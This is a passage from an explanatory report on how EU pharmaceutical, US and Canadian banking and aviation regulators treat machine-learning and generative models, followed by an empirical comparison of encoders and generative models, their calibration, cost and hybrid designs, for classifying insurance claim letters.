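The rules on who may handle the test data are the strictest part of the draft. If the firm sets the test photographs aside from a larger collection, the engineers who train the model must never have had access to them. Software must log every access, and no copies may exist elsewhere. The firm must also record when and how many times it used the data, which would expose a team that tried 20 retrained models and kept the one that happened to score best. Employees who have seen the test data may not train the same model.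 If a firm is too small for that, they must work in a pair with a colleague who hasn't seen it. A tablet that the firm photographed for training generally can't appear in the test, even in a new photograph.

During the test, the system has to record which features led to each classification. The draft suggests using feature attribution or heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the result. Someone has to review these before the firm approves the test. If staff photographed the chipped tablets under a different lamp from the rest, the heat map might show that the classifier was reacting to the lamp's reflection. The firm should then reject the model, even if its scores were excellent.

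This requirement applies to testing. The draft doesn't require an explanation for each tablet the classifier rejects in production, whereas a US lender has to identify its reasons for every refusal.

The system must also log a confidence score for each test result, where applicable, and have a threshold below which the classifier doesn't decide. The firm might accept tablets with a defect score under 0.05, reject those above 0.60 and mark the rest as "undecided" for a person to check. If 1% of a day's 400,000 tablets were undecided, inspectors would still have to check 4,000.

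Once the classifier is in use, change control covers the model, the system around it and the whole process, including the physical objects being photographed. A shinier coating therefore counts as a change, and the firm has to document it, decide whether to test again and justify any decision not to. The firm must also watch for unauthorised changes, falling performance and inputs that drift away from what it tested. The tablet classifiers that did worse on a second collection of photographs in Mahmood and colleagues' study had not changed, so change control on the model alone would not have caught the problem.

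An encoder that sorted written complaints about a medicine could meet all these requirements in much the same way. Very few of them depend on the model being deterministic.

### Less testing in exchange for more human review

The draft lets firms test a model less when it only advises a person who makes the decision. The firm must then describe that person's responsibility in the model's intended use, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. If the process is critical and the model has had little testing, somebody may have to check every output.

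In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes how such reviews can fail. A client had built an AI tool that read reports of deviations (departures from approved procedure) and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every proposal. When Bhandari and the client later compared a few months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It gave low scores to reports without words such as "sterile", although some of those deviations should have been rated high risk.

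Each proposal looked reasonable to the person reviewing it, so reading single reports more carefully might not have helped. Determinism wouldn't have helped either, since a repeatable tool would have underrated the same reports every time. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anybody uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. This is one consultant's story, but the remedy he draws from it, comparing results by group, takes little work and applies to any kind of model.

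### The industry's objections and EMA's reply

The consultation, which closed on 7 October 2025, drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February meeting by EMA (2026). The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, ISPE (2025), submitted some of the most detailed. It asked the regulators to let firms use any type of model in critical applications, including models that keep learning, if they evaluate it rigorously and justify it by its risk. It mainly argued that the restriction would hold back innovation, which the Commission's own pharmaceutical strategy is supposed to support.

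ISPE also objected to the division into critical and non-critical uses. International guidance on quality risk in medicines treats risk as a matter of degree, and a companion document sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. The draft also doesn't define a "direct" impact. I think this is ISPE's best point, because the definition can decide whether a model is allowed. If a language model that proposes a cleaning schedule affects product quality directly, the draft prohibits it. If not, the firm needs only a qualified person to check the schedule. Without a definition, a cautious firm might treat nearly every use as critical.

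ISPE's proposals on evidence are weaker. It argued that measures such as F1 don't suit generated text and suggested others, including the Brier score, relevance and coherence. The Brier score is a good measure for any model that outputs probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model gives a 0.9 chance that a tablet is defective, it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when the tablet is defective and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is sound, so lower is better. But a batch record with the wrong impurity limit can still be relevant and coherent. ISPE also proposed deleting most of the detail on keeping test data separate, because firms may find it hard to apply. Together, these changes would allow less predictable models and loosen the tests for them.

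Other industry associations made a similar request at the February meeting, and the regulators replied that they had no position yet. By May they were more open. *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) is an interview with Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors. He said the drafters would consider shifting the focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to its impact on product quality and patient safety, and to how firms can reduce the risks, but he did not promise the change.

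EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), asked experts about guardrails, which are checks that block or flag a model's unsuitable inputs and outputs. It asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, and whether they stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether guardrails might take so much effort that a firm would do better not to use generative AI.

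People from industry associations were due to lead all six topics on the first day, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). The drafters reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but the organisations that wanted the exclusion relaxed had most of the speaking time.

EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but none seems to have appeared. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The inspectors plan to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. Until then, the exclusion of generative models remains a proposal, and its drafters are reconsidering it.

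### Could a generative model meet the other requirements?

If EMA dropped only the exclusion, generative models would still be hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Drapeau names four difficulties, some much more serious than others.

A firm can't show that its existing test data was absent from the training data of a model that somebody else trained on much of the internet, but the draft allows it to collect test data after training has finished. Deviation reports that employees wrote after the vendor froze a model snapshot can't have been in its training data, though very similar ones might have been. Most encoders have the same problem, because they also start from general training on text or images that the firm didn't choose.

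Drapeau also points out that a generative model's account of its reasoning is only more output. Feature attribution works on a generative model that scores a few labels in one pass, but for a long document it would have to explain thousands of tokens one at a time.

The third difficulty is measuring confidence. When a model generates a document, it can assign a high probability to every word of a false sentence, so a threshold on those probabilities may not catch the error. If the model only chooses among fixed labels, the firm can check on test cases whether answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, as it would for an encoder.

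The last is change control, which a firm can't fully apply to a rented model but can apply to its own copy.

So most of the trouble comes from long outputs and from models hosted by a vendor. The draft excludes a generative model that the firm hosts itself and uses only to pick a label, though such a model could probably satisfy the draft's detailed clauses.

Drapeau's own proposal starts from the fact that drug makers already rely on employees, who give different answers on different days. GMP requires training, procedures, monitoring and a named person who is accountable, but it doesn't require people to be deterministic. He compares his approach to a test in which operators run a sterile production line with a liquid that microbes grow in, instead of the drug. If anything grows, the room and the operators fail together. He would likewise qualify a particular person to use a particular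 version of a system for a particular task, and repeat the qualification when any of these changed.

The comparison with people has limits, because an operator's bad day affects one shift, while a fault in a model can affect every batch. The reviewer also sees a finished text that looks the same whether it is right or wrong, as Drapeau concedes. He proposes testing reviewers on specific failures, for example by checking whether they notice an invented reference or an altered fact when they are short of time. That is much better than a certificate of "AI awareness", and a firm could start now with non-critical uses.

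### US bank guidance covers the middle

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on model risk that US banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the old guidance as letter SR 11-7 and the new guidance as SR 26-2. Its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

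This definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain covered.

If a large bank used a rule like Earnest's old green-card requirement to decide which loan applicants to refuse, the guidance would not apply, although that rule refused people outright. If the bank used an encoder, the guidance would apply. If it then replaced the encoder with a generative model that scored the same labels in one pass, the guidance would apparently stop applying, even though the applicants and decisions were the same.

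For the models it still covers, the guidance keeps the main ideas of the old one. Banks should validate a model by examining:

- its design, assumptions and data, using benchmarks or interpretability measures where theory is of little help
- how its predictions compare with what happened, for example whether about 3% of the borrowers it rated 3% likely to default did so
- whether it continues to perform as customers, products and markets change

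Experts with enough independence and authority to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life. Banks normally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need may start using it sooner if it limits or closely monitors the model.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may refuse to share its code or data, but the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and check its results against outcomes. The bank should also document any changes it makes to adapt the model to its business. These principles would suit a rented language model well, but because of the footnote, nobody has formally applied them to one.

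The 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its limits were. The new text has only a short paragraph on how documentation helps with continuity and with fixing problems. The old wording would be much more useful to an auditor who arrives years later.

Unlike the old guidance, the new guidance comes with a promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model management. Protiviti (2026), a consulting firm, describes the old approach as prescriptive, with examiners free to criticise banks that departed from it. According to an opinion article in American Banker, the difference may be less clear, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,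 had found that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule despite its label. The article supports removing generative AI from a framework that didn't fit, but criticises the agencies for putting nothing in its place.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. It also withdrew several older documents, among them its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

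### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's framework of November 2026 partly fills the gap. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative AI and agents, since the April guidance covers other models. The framework sorts uses by factors other than technology, and an examiner may look at the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it.

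The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal documents. An agent might, for instance, pay every invoice under $10,000 from an approved supplier. If a fraudster changes the supplier's bank details, the agent will pay the fraudster every time until somebody notices. The drafting model may write a different memo each time, but an employee reads it before anyone acts on it.

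Variation in outputs doesn't disqualify a system under this approach. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may account for expected variability when it sets its performance measures and alarm levels, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The amount and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake.

The framework has a component on auditability, but other parts are relevant to it too. Banks may treat prompts, outputs and logs as data they need to govern, and may keep an inventory that links each system to its owner, origin and permitted uses. The framework also recognises that a system's opacity and speed can make an outcome harder to explain, but that the bank has the same legal duty to explain it.

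None of this is compulsory. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the document, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks still have good reason to read the document, because their examiners have read it. But because it mostly lists things that banks "may" do, two examiners could reasonably ask two banks for quite different evidence about the same system.

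The three US and European documents treat the same systems as follows:

| System | Draft Annex 22 | SR 26-2 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule that makes final decisions | Not covered, since nobody trained it; Annex 11 applies | Not covered | Risk depends on consequences |
| Frozen, deterministic classifier | Covered in critical uses | Covered | Mostly left to SR 26-2 |
| Classifier that keeps learning in use | Should not be used in critical applications | Covered | Mostly left to SR 26-2 |
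| Generative model that decides | Should not be used in critical applications | Not covered | Risk depends on consequences, probably high |
| Generative model that drafts internal notes | Allowed, with a qualified person responsible | Not covered | Risk depends on consequences, probably low |

### Canada's guideline and European aviation

Canada has taken a broader approach for its banks and insurers. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It defines a model as an application of theory, judgment or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. The definition has no exception for generative AI, and it is wide enough to include a scorecard whose points an employee chose by judgment. Each institution rates the risk of its models and applies more scrutiny to the higher-rated ones.

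A Canadian bank that replaced an encoder with a generative model would therefore keep it in the same inventory, probably with a higher rating. The headline of Friesen (2026), *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, gives a fair idea of how the industry understands the guideline. E-23 leaves a lot to each institution's judgment, so it is no more precise than the US documents about what a bank must log. Its advantage is that a bank can decide whether to validate a system without first settling whether it counts as generative.

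European aviation combines the two approaches. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that learn before approval and stay frozen in service, which is a restriction by type. It then sorts applications by how much they take over from people, from assisting a pilot to acting with considerable independence, and calls for more evidence as they take over more. The paper is guidance for early applicants, and later rules may differ.

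### Does exclusion mean prohibition?

The draft Annex 22 does not apply to generative models, and it also instructs firms not to use them in critical applications. Without that instruction, a firm could still have used a language model in those applications under Annex 11 and the general rules on validation. The instruction would also give inspectors a clear sentence to cite.

Even so, the ban may not be absolute. Under the introduction to the EU's GMP guidelines, firms may use other methods if they have validated them and the methods give at least equivalent assurance of quality. A firm could argue that its self-hosted model meets that standard, but few are likely to try, because the inspector hearing the argument could find the factory out of compliance.

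SR 26-2 prohibits nothing, and its footnote directs banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls a generative model needs. This creates uncertainty, probably most of all for banks with few specialists. A large bank can apply the old validation principles to a language model on its own initiative and show the results to its examiner. A smaller bank may not know what controls would be enough, and may either avoid the technology or adopt it with little testing because nobody asked for more. Both must still follow the laws that apply to the decision, such as the duty to give a refused applicant accurate reasons.

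There is a decent case for restricting models by type. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a model is frozen and whether it gives the same output for the same input. The consequences of a failure are a matter of judgment, and the firm usually judges them first, as insurers do in their regulators' questionnaire. Rules by type also spare inspectors from evaluating evidence they may not yet be trained to weigh.

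Rules that restrict models by type sometimes exclude the better system. If inspectors miss 3% of defective tablets, a frozen classifier misses 2% and a generative model with varying outputs misses 1%, the draft would allow the classifier and reject the generative model, so more defective tablets would reach patients. The example assumes that the firm could measure the 1% reliably and that the figure would still hold after the vendor's next update. This assumption is safer for a model the firm keeps than for one it rents.

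The draft Annex 22 already goes partly by consequence, because its restrictions apply only to critical uses. The dispute is about what should happen once a use is critical. If EMA does replace the determinism condition, the final text will need another requirement, such as a maximum error rate, measured over repeated runs and with a stated level of confidence. It would also need a rule for models that the firm can't freeze. The experts at the workshop had questions about both.

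## Choosing between an encoder and a generative model

Since the insurer may use either kind of model for its claim letters, it has to compare how well they do the task. The comparison became harder in September 2026, when TypeSafe released Jev, a hosted *decision model*. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. OpenAI and others offered similar systems within weeks. Some decision models are encoders, some are generative models with a different interface, and TypeSafe hasn't disclosed which kind Jev is. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers from Jev's first nine days and found no evidence that the format is more accurate than reading label probabilities from an ordinary language model. If the insurer wants three scores instead of a paragraph, it can get them from either an encoder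 or a generative model.

### Current encoders

BERT, which Google released in 2018, accepts at most 512 tokens, which is why the ends of the insurer's longer letters were cut off. Its best-known replacement is ModernBERT, by Benjamin Warner and colleagues. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives ModernBERT's input limit as 8,192 tokens and its two sizes as 139 million and 395 million parameters. The 640-token letter about a leak that had gone on "for months" would have fit within ModernBERT's limit.

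Several newer encoders build on the same ideas. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish encoder, reports that EuroBERT covers European languages and that mmBERT extends the design to more than 1,800 languages. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a compact encoder meant for both classification and search. Other versions are adapted to particular fields. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026), further training on legal text modestly raised the large ModernBERT's average score on tests of legal knowledge, from 36% to 41%.

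Ettin, another successor, gives the cleanest evidence on whether encoders are inherently better at this kind of work. Its developers trained encoders and generative models of matching shapes on the same data in the same order. According to *NeoMME* (2026), the encoders did better at classification and search, and the generative models did better at writing. But buyers usually compare a small encoder with a generative model hundreds or thousands of times its size.

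### Accuracy

The table gives macro-F1 scores from three studies published in 2026. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Task | Training examples | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Short phrases, good or bad | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
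| News, 4 topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Financial disclosures, 11 types of inconsistency | 4,158 | 61.4 | 58.9 (GPT-5.4) |
| English Reddit posts, 4 emotions | 24,802 | 77.8 | 56.3 (GPT-6 Luna) |
| German Reddit posts, 4 emotions | 1,388 | 71.2 | 85.4 (GPT-6 Luna) |

The first four rows come from *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026). It used encoders older than ModernBERT and a Claude model that Anthropic has since retired, so both columns are out of date.

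The financial row is closer to the insurer's work. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the type of contradiction in short passages, such as one that requires a certificate in one sentence and makes it voluntary in another. The encoder's accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 61.3% for prompted GPT-5.4 and 62.9% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model after further training on the same examples as the encoder. The encoder has 300 million parameters and took about four minutes to train, while the Qwen model took two and a half hours. Language models wrote all the passages, and some of these models belonged to the same families as the models under test, which may have helped the generative models.

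Kumar and colleagues also found that the same encoder scored only 27.1% when they trained just the small added layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. That was 35 points lower than when they trained the whole network.

The last two rows point in opposite directions. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems, used without further training, with encoders trained on each of ten collections of social-media posts. The three best of the five systems (GPT-6 Luna, Jev and OpenAI's decision model) scored on average about one point lower than the encoders. The study is too small to rule out a gap of four or five points, and on a new collection either approach could win by around 20 points.

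Labelling conventions probably explain much of this spread. In the English Reddit collection, "joy" covers many kinds of positive feeling, and Jev labelled 306 of 2,034 "joy" posts as anger. An encoder trained on the collection learns the convention. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) describes a language model that took a bank customer's question, "How do I locate my card?", to be about a lost card. In the bank's data, such questions come from customers still waiting for a new card, and a simple classifier that looked up similar past questions classified the question correctly.

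An insurer has conventions like this too. Its adjusters may treat any damp cabinet base as a sign of a slow leak, and an encoder trained on their decisions will learn this convention along with the adjusters' bad habits. With a generative model, somebody would have to notice the convention and write it into the prompt.

The same pattern appears in legal text with older models. In *Text to Trust* (2025), a trained BERT scored 89.2% F1 at finding unfair clauses in terms of service, and five prompted OpenAI models scored 44 to 58%. Each OpenAI model caught at least 89% of the unfair clauses, but GPT-4o raised more than two false alarms for every unfair clause it caught. In *LAMUS* (2026), where models sorted sentences from US court opinions by their role in the argument, further training helped most, while adding worked examples to the prompt often lowered accuracy. In *Cited but Not Consulted*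 (2026), by contrast, prompted models beat the published scores of trained BERT models on three legal benchmarks, but they faced a simplified version of the tasks, and the paper does not present the result as a win.

In medicine, *StudyTypeTeller* sorted research papers into 14 types of study. Trained BERT models scored 0.80 to 0.84, and the best one beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of these studies includes the strongest generative models on sale in late 2026. Those models would presumably do better on tasks that depend on understanding, but no better at guessing an unstated convention.

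### How many labelled examples an encoder needs

An encoder needs labelled examples before it can be used. According to *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026), a 2025 study by Branislav Pecher and colleagues found that trained models need about 100 examples on average to match prompted language models, but can need thousands on yes-or-no tasks.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the curve for Laya, a decision model built on ModernBERT. They trained it on between 143 and 2,818 short messages, such as support requests to route to a department, and tested it on 1,065 others:

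| Training messages | Laya | Simple word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

The word-based classifier calculates a linear score by adding up a weight for each word or fragment. With 143 examples it was far behind, but with 2,818 the two were too close to separate. The insurer could calculate each word's contribution to the score exactly, which matters for a firm that must give people reasons for its decisions. An insurer with thousands of closed claims should try one before it buys anything else. However, Khan and Misri's test messages came from the same language model as the training messages, so real letters would probably be harder to classify.

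### Whether the confidence means anything

The insurer pays a claim without a visit if the encoder's score for "pay" is above 0.90. This makes sense only if such scores are right about as often as they imply. *Expected calibration error* measures how far a model falls short of that. The tester sorts predictions into bins by the model's confidence in its chosen label, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

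error = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the 2,000 test claims, on which claims-encoder 4.1 was right 1,900 times, divide like this:

| Confidence | Claims | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 1,600 | 0.99 | 1,568 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.92 | 172 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
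| 0.65 to 0.90 | 100 | 0.78 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Below 0.65 | 100 | 0.56 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

The error is the sum of the last column, 0.027, which looks small. The bottom row, which includes the burst-pipe letter at 0.58, contributes the most. The encoder is underconfident there, which leads to some needless visits by the insurer. The second row contributes less but is more worrying, because the insurer pays claims in that range automatically and one answer in seven is wrong. A firm should therefore check the bins around its own cut-offs as well as the average.

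Piccolo and colleagues measured expected calibration errors of 0.129 and 0.134 for their trained encoders, against 0.088 to 0.098 for three decision models. The encoders were much too confident. A standard correction is to divide the raw scores by a single number before applying softmax, as the sampling temperature does, with the number chosen using a set of labelled cases. This reduced the encoders' error to about 0.05, and the difference from the decision models was no longer detectable.

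Dividing the raw scores by a fixed positive number never changes which label ranks first, but it can change how a claim is handled. If "pay" scores 4 and the other two labels score 1 and 0, "pay" gets a probability of 0.94, which is enough for automatic payment. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that probability to 0.74, and the claim goes to an adjuster. The divisor therefore belongs on the release list with the cut-offs.

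Generative models are harder to calibrate for practical reasons. GPT-6 Luna's interface returned a probability only for the model's chosen answer, so Piccolo and colleagues couldn't measure its calibration. Even when probabilities are available, the training that makes a model agreeable to talk to may distort them, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

### Cost, speed and hosting

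Valdes Gonzalez put the cost of processing a million film reviews at $12 to $33 for encoders and $843 to $1,175 for prompted models, or up to $2,120 with worked examples in the prompt. The reviews average about 330 tokens, close to the length of a claim letter. An insurer with 100,000 letters a year would pay at most about $3 for an encoder and around $100 for a prompted model, both less than the $200 cost of one adjuster visit. Newer interfaces have narrowed the gap, and the decision models that Piccolo and colleagues rented cost about $20 per million requests.

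Labelling costs far more. If two adjusters each label 2,800 letters at five minutes a letter, the work takes about 470 hours in total. Running costs matter mainly to organisations that make hundreds of millions of decisions, such as a bank that scores every card payment.

Valdes Gonzalez claims a large speed advantage for encoders, but his own figures are mixed. On film reviews, the three encoders had median response times of 235 to 622 milliseconds, and GPT-4o, at about 345, was faster than two of them. The encoders were running on two ordinary processor cores with 2 gigabytes of memory, and a graphics chip would have made them much quicker. Piccolo and colleagues found that OpenAI's decision model took 229 milliseconds and GPT-6 Luna, the model underneath it, took 1,107, with equivalent accuracy. So a good part of the speed usually credited to encoders comes from not writing text, though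 a policyholder who receives the decision by letter won't notice delays this short.

The encoders run on modest hardware, so they are also cheap to keep for years. An insurer can keep a downloaded generative model too, but at greater expense. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* describes a self-hosted pipeline that reproduced every document byte for byte but took 18% longer to run. It also notes that stored outputs alone can't show that the validated system would still produce them.

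Reproducibility is still weakest for rented models, because vendors retire them. Piccolo and colleagues could not record a dated version of OpenAI's two systems because the interface did not return one. One of their collections happened to contain 1,431 duplicated posts, which served as a test of repeatability. GPT-6 Luna gave the two copies different labels 4.0% of the time, and Jev did so 1.1% of the time. OpenAI's decision model, the encoders and the models the researchers ran on their own machines always gave both copies the same label.

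### Unfamiliar inputs

Encoders do worst on text unlike their training data. Piccolo and colleagues tested encoders trained on one collection of posts on the other collections, and scores fell by 16 points for one type and 9.5 for the other. The untrained systems beat these encoders by 8 to 15 points.

Medical results can be worse. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026), ModernBERT was about 72% accurate on a yes-or-no question in the clinical dataset it had trained on, but about 55% accurate on another dataset, little better than a coin toss. *Integrating Wound Images and Clinical Text for Pressure Injury Assessment* reports that BERT graded pressure sores from written notes with 99.5% accuracy on the test set. On a separate validation set, the conventional text models, including BERT, were only 16 to 20% accurate.

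An encoder's output doesn't show when its accuracy has dropped on unfamiliar text. On unfamiliar collections, the encoders' calibration error rose to between 0.195 and 0.226, so their confidence scores stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. If a storm brings the insurer its first letters about hail, the encoder will still assign "pay", "refer" and "refuse" probabilities that add up to 100%.

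Generative models handle new material better but also struggle to notice when none of the options fits. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on medical decisions. When one test replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", most models, including accurate ones, were poor at choosing it. Whichever model it buys, the insurer needs a separate check that sends unusual letters to a person. The check can find these letters with little computation by comparing the encoder's list of numbers for each new letter with those of its training letters.

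### Where generative models do better

When there are few labels, a generative model is the better choice. A new insurer with 50 closed claims has too few examples to train a good encoder. On the German posts, which had only 1,388 training examples, GPT-6 Luna beat the trained encoder by 14 points.

Adding categories is also easier with a generative model. To add a fourth outcome, "request documents", an insurer using an encoder has to label letters for it, retrain the model, and deal with the negative flips that retraining causes. An insurer using a generative model can add a sentence to the prompt and rerun the regression test the same day. It has to rerun the whole test because the new sentence may affect the other three outcomes.

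Long files can also favour a generative model. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for a letter and a few pages of policy. Llama 3.1, a generative model from 2024, accepts 128,000 tokens, according to *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025). That is enough for the letter, the full policy, two surveyors' reports and three years of correspondence.

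Finally, some decisions require combining facts. The burst-pipe claim depends on whether the drip came from the joint that burst, whether the policy was in force before Christmas, and what the exclusion covers. A model that writes out intermediate steps can look at these one by one. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps on 546 emergency admissions with 12 possible diseases. The paper's system, which scores a list of options at each step and never writes text, was 86.5% accurate and took a median of 2.2 seconds. Agents that wrote out their work were between 86.1% and 91.7% accurate and took more than 90 seconds. The best agent was about five points more accurate than the scoring system, which could well justify the wait in an emergency ward. The scoring system was easier to investigate, though. It was confident and wrong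 in four cases, and the researchers traced each one to a single imaging report.

### Four combined designs

An insurer can use a generative model where flexibility helps and a repeatable method for the decision itself.

#### A generative model labels the training data and an encoder decides

The insurer uses a generative model to label 3,000 closed letters, with the policy wording and the adjusters' manual in the prompt. A second model from another developer labels the same letters without access to the first model's labels, and an adjuster decides where the two disagree. Engineers then train the encoder on the labelled letters, test it on the 2,000 claims that adjusters labelled by hand, and freeze it, after which the insurer no longer uses the generative models in the process.

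Every decision can be replayed, as with any encoder. The labelling doesn't need to be repeatable, because the insurer keeps the labels, the prompt and the model names.

Errors enter through labels that both models get wrong in the same way. Khan and Misri tested the effect of wrong labels by corrupting some of their training data. With 10% of labels wrong at random, accuracy didn't change detectably. Corrupting 20% at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while switching 20% to the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4. Real mistakes tend to be of the second kind. When an independent model relabelled the test messages, it chose the easily confused option in about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions.

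Suppose both labelling models treat any mention of an old drip as grounds for refusal. Because they agree, no adjuster will see those letters, and the encoder will learn to refuse such claims with high confidence and perfect consistency. The insurer would find the error only with a test set that people have labelled. If it labels the test set with the same generative models, the encoder's wrong refusals will be scored as correct.

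#### A generative model extracts facts and fixed rules decide

Here the model never sees the question of whether to pay. It fills in a form, and a short program applies rules to the form. For the burst-pipe letter the form might be:

```
cause          burst pipe
amount         2840
earlier leak   yes     "dripping a bit since before Christmas"

Rules, in order
1  policy not in force      refuse
2  earlier leak = yes       refer
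3  amount under 1000        pay
4  anything else            refer
```

A program first checks that the quotation appears word for word in the letter. Rule 2 then refers the claim because the policyholder mentioned an earlier leak, so the insurer can truthfully give her that reason when it writes to say it wants to inspect the damage.

The decision can always be recomputed from the stored form, but the form can be regenerated only if the insurer hosts the model and has made it deterministic.

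The quotation check catches facts that the model invented, but not facts that it missed. If the claim had been for $840 and the model had entered "not stated" for the earlier leak, rule 3 would have approved payment, and the record would have shown no error. Adjusters should therefore read a sample of letters where the form says "not stated". Unclear field wording can also cause errors. For example, "earlier leak" might include a tap that dripped in another room, or it might not. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) advises insurers to define such fields before a model fills them, so that the same wording is treated the same way in every claim.

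The nearest published evidence comes from medicine. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a language model that decides whether a patient's message signals an emergency. The model caught 56.5% of emergencies when given only a list of danger signs and 83.7% when the clinicians' decision rules were written out. An auditable version caught 81.0%, which is within the margin of error of 83.7%. Auditability therefore reduced detection little, if at all, but the auditable version still missed nearly one emergency in five.

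A variant in *A Two-Stage Architecture for NDA Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to divide non-disclosure agreements into clauses and a trained encoder to classify each one. If the language model drops a clause, the encoder cannot classify it.

#### A generative model drafts rules and people freeze them

The insurer gives the model its manual and some closed letters and asks for a program that sorts letters. An engineer and an adjuster read every line, run the program on the 2,000 test claims, correct it and sign it off. One of its rules might be:

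```
if the letter contains any of: drip, leak, seep, damp
and any of: since, for weeks, for months
then refer
```

This design runs no model in production, so it gives exactly the same result on any computer, and the rule that fired is the reason for the decision. At a US bank, a program of this kind might fall outside the guidance on model risk.

The burst-pipe letter contains "dripping" and "since", so the rule refers it. The rule also refers a letter that reads "we have lived here since 2011 and never had a leak", which leads to a needless visit. More seriously, it misses "it has been wet under there as long as I can remember", which matches neither list. Reviewers who read the rule will probably spot the risk of needless visits, because they can test sentences against the listed words. To spot the risk of missed letters, they have to think of words that aren't listed, which is harder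 when there is a long list of sensible rules.

This design suits letters that follow a form or use a standard vocabulary. On free text, the insurer should expect it to do worse than a good encoder, and can measure the gap on the 2,000 test claims. Rules that fail are still useful to the adjusters as a list of phrases to look for.

#### A self-hosted generative model scores the labels in one pass

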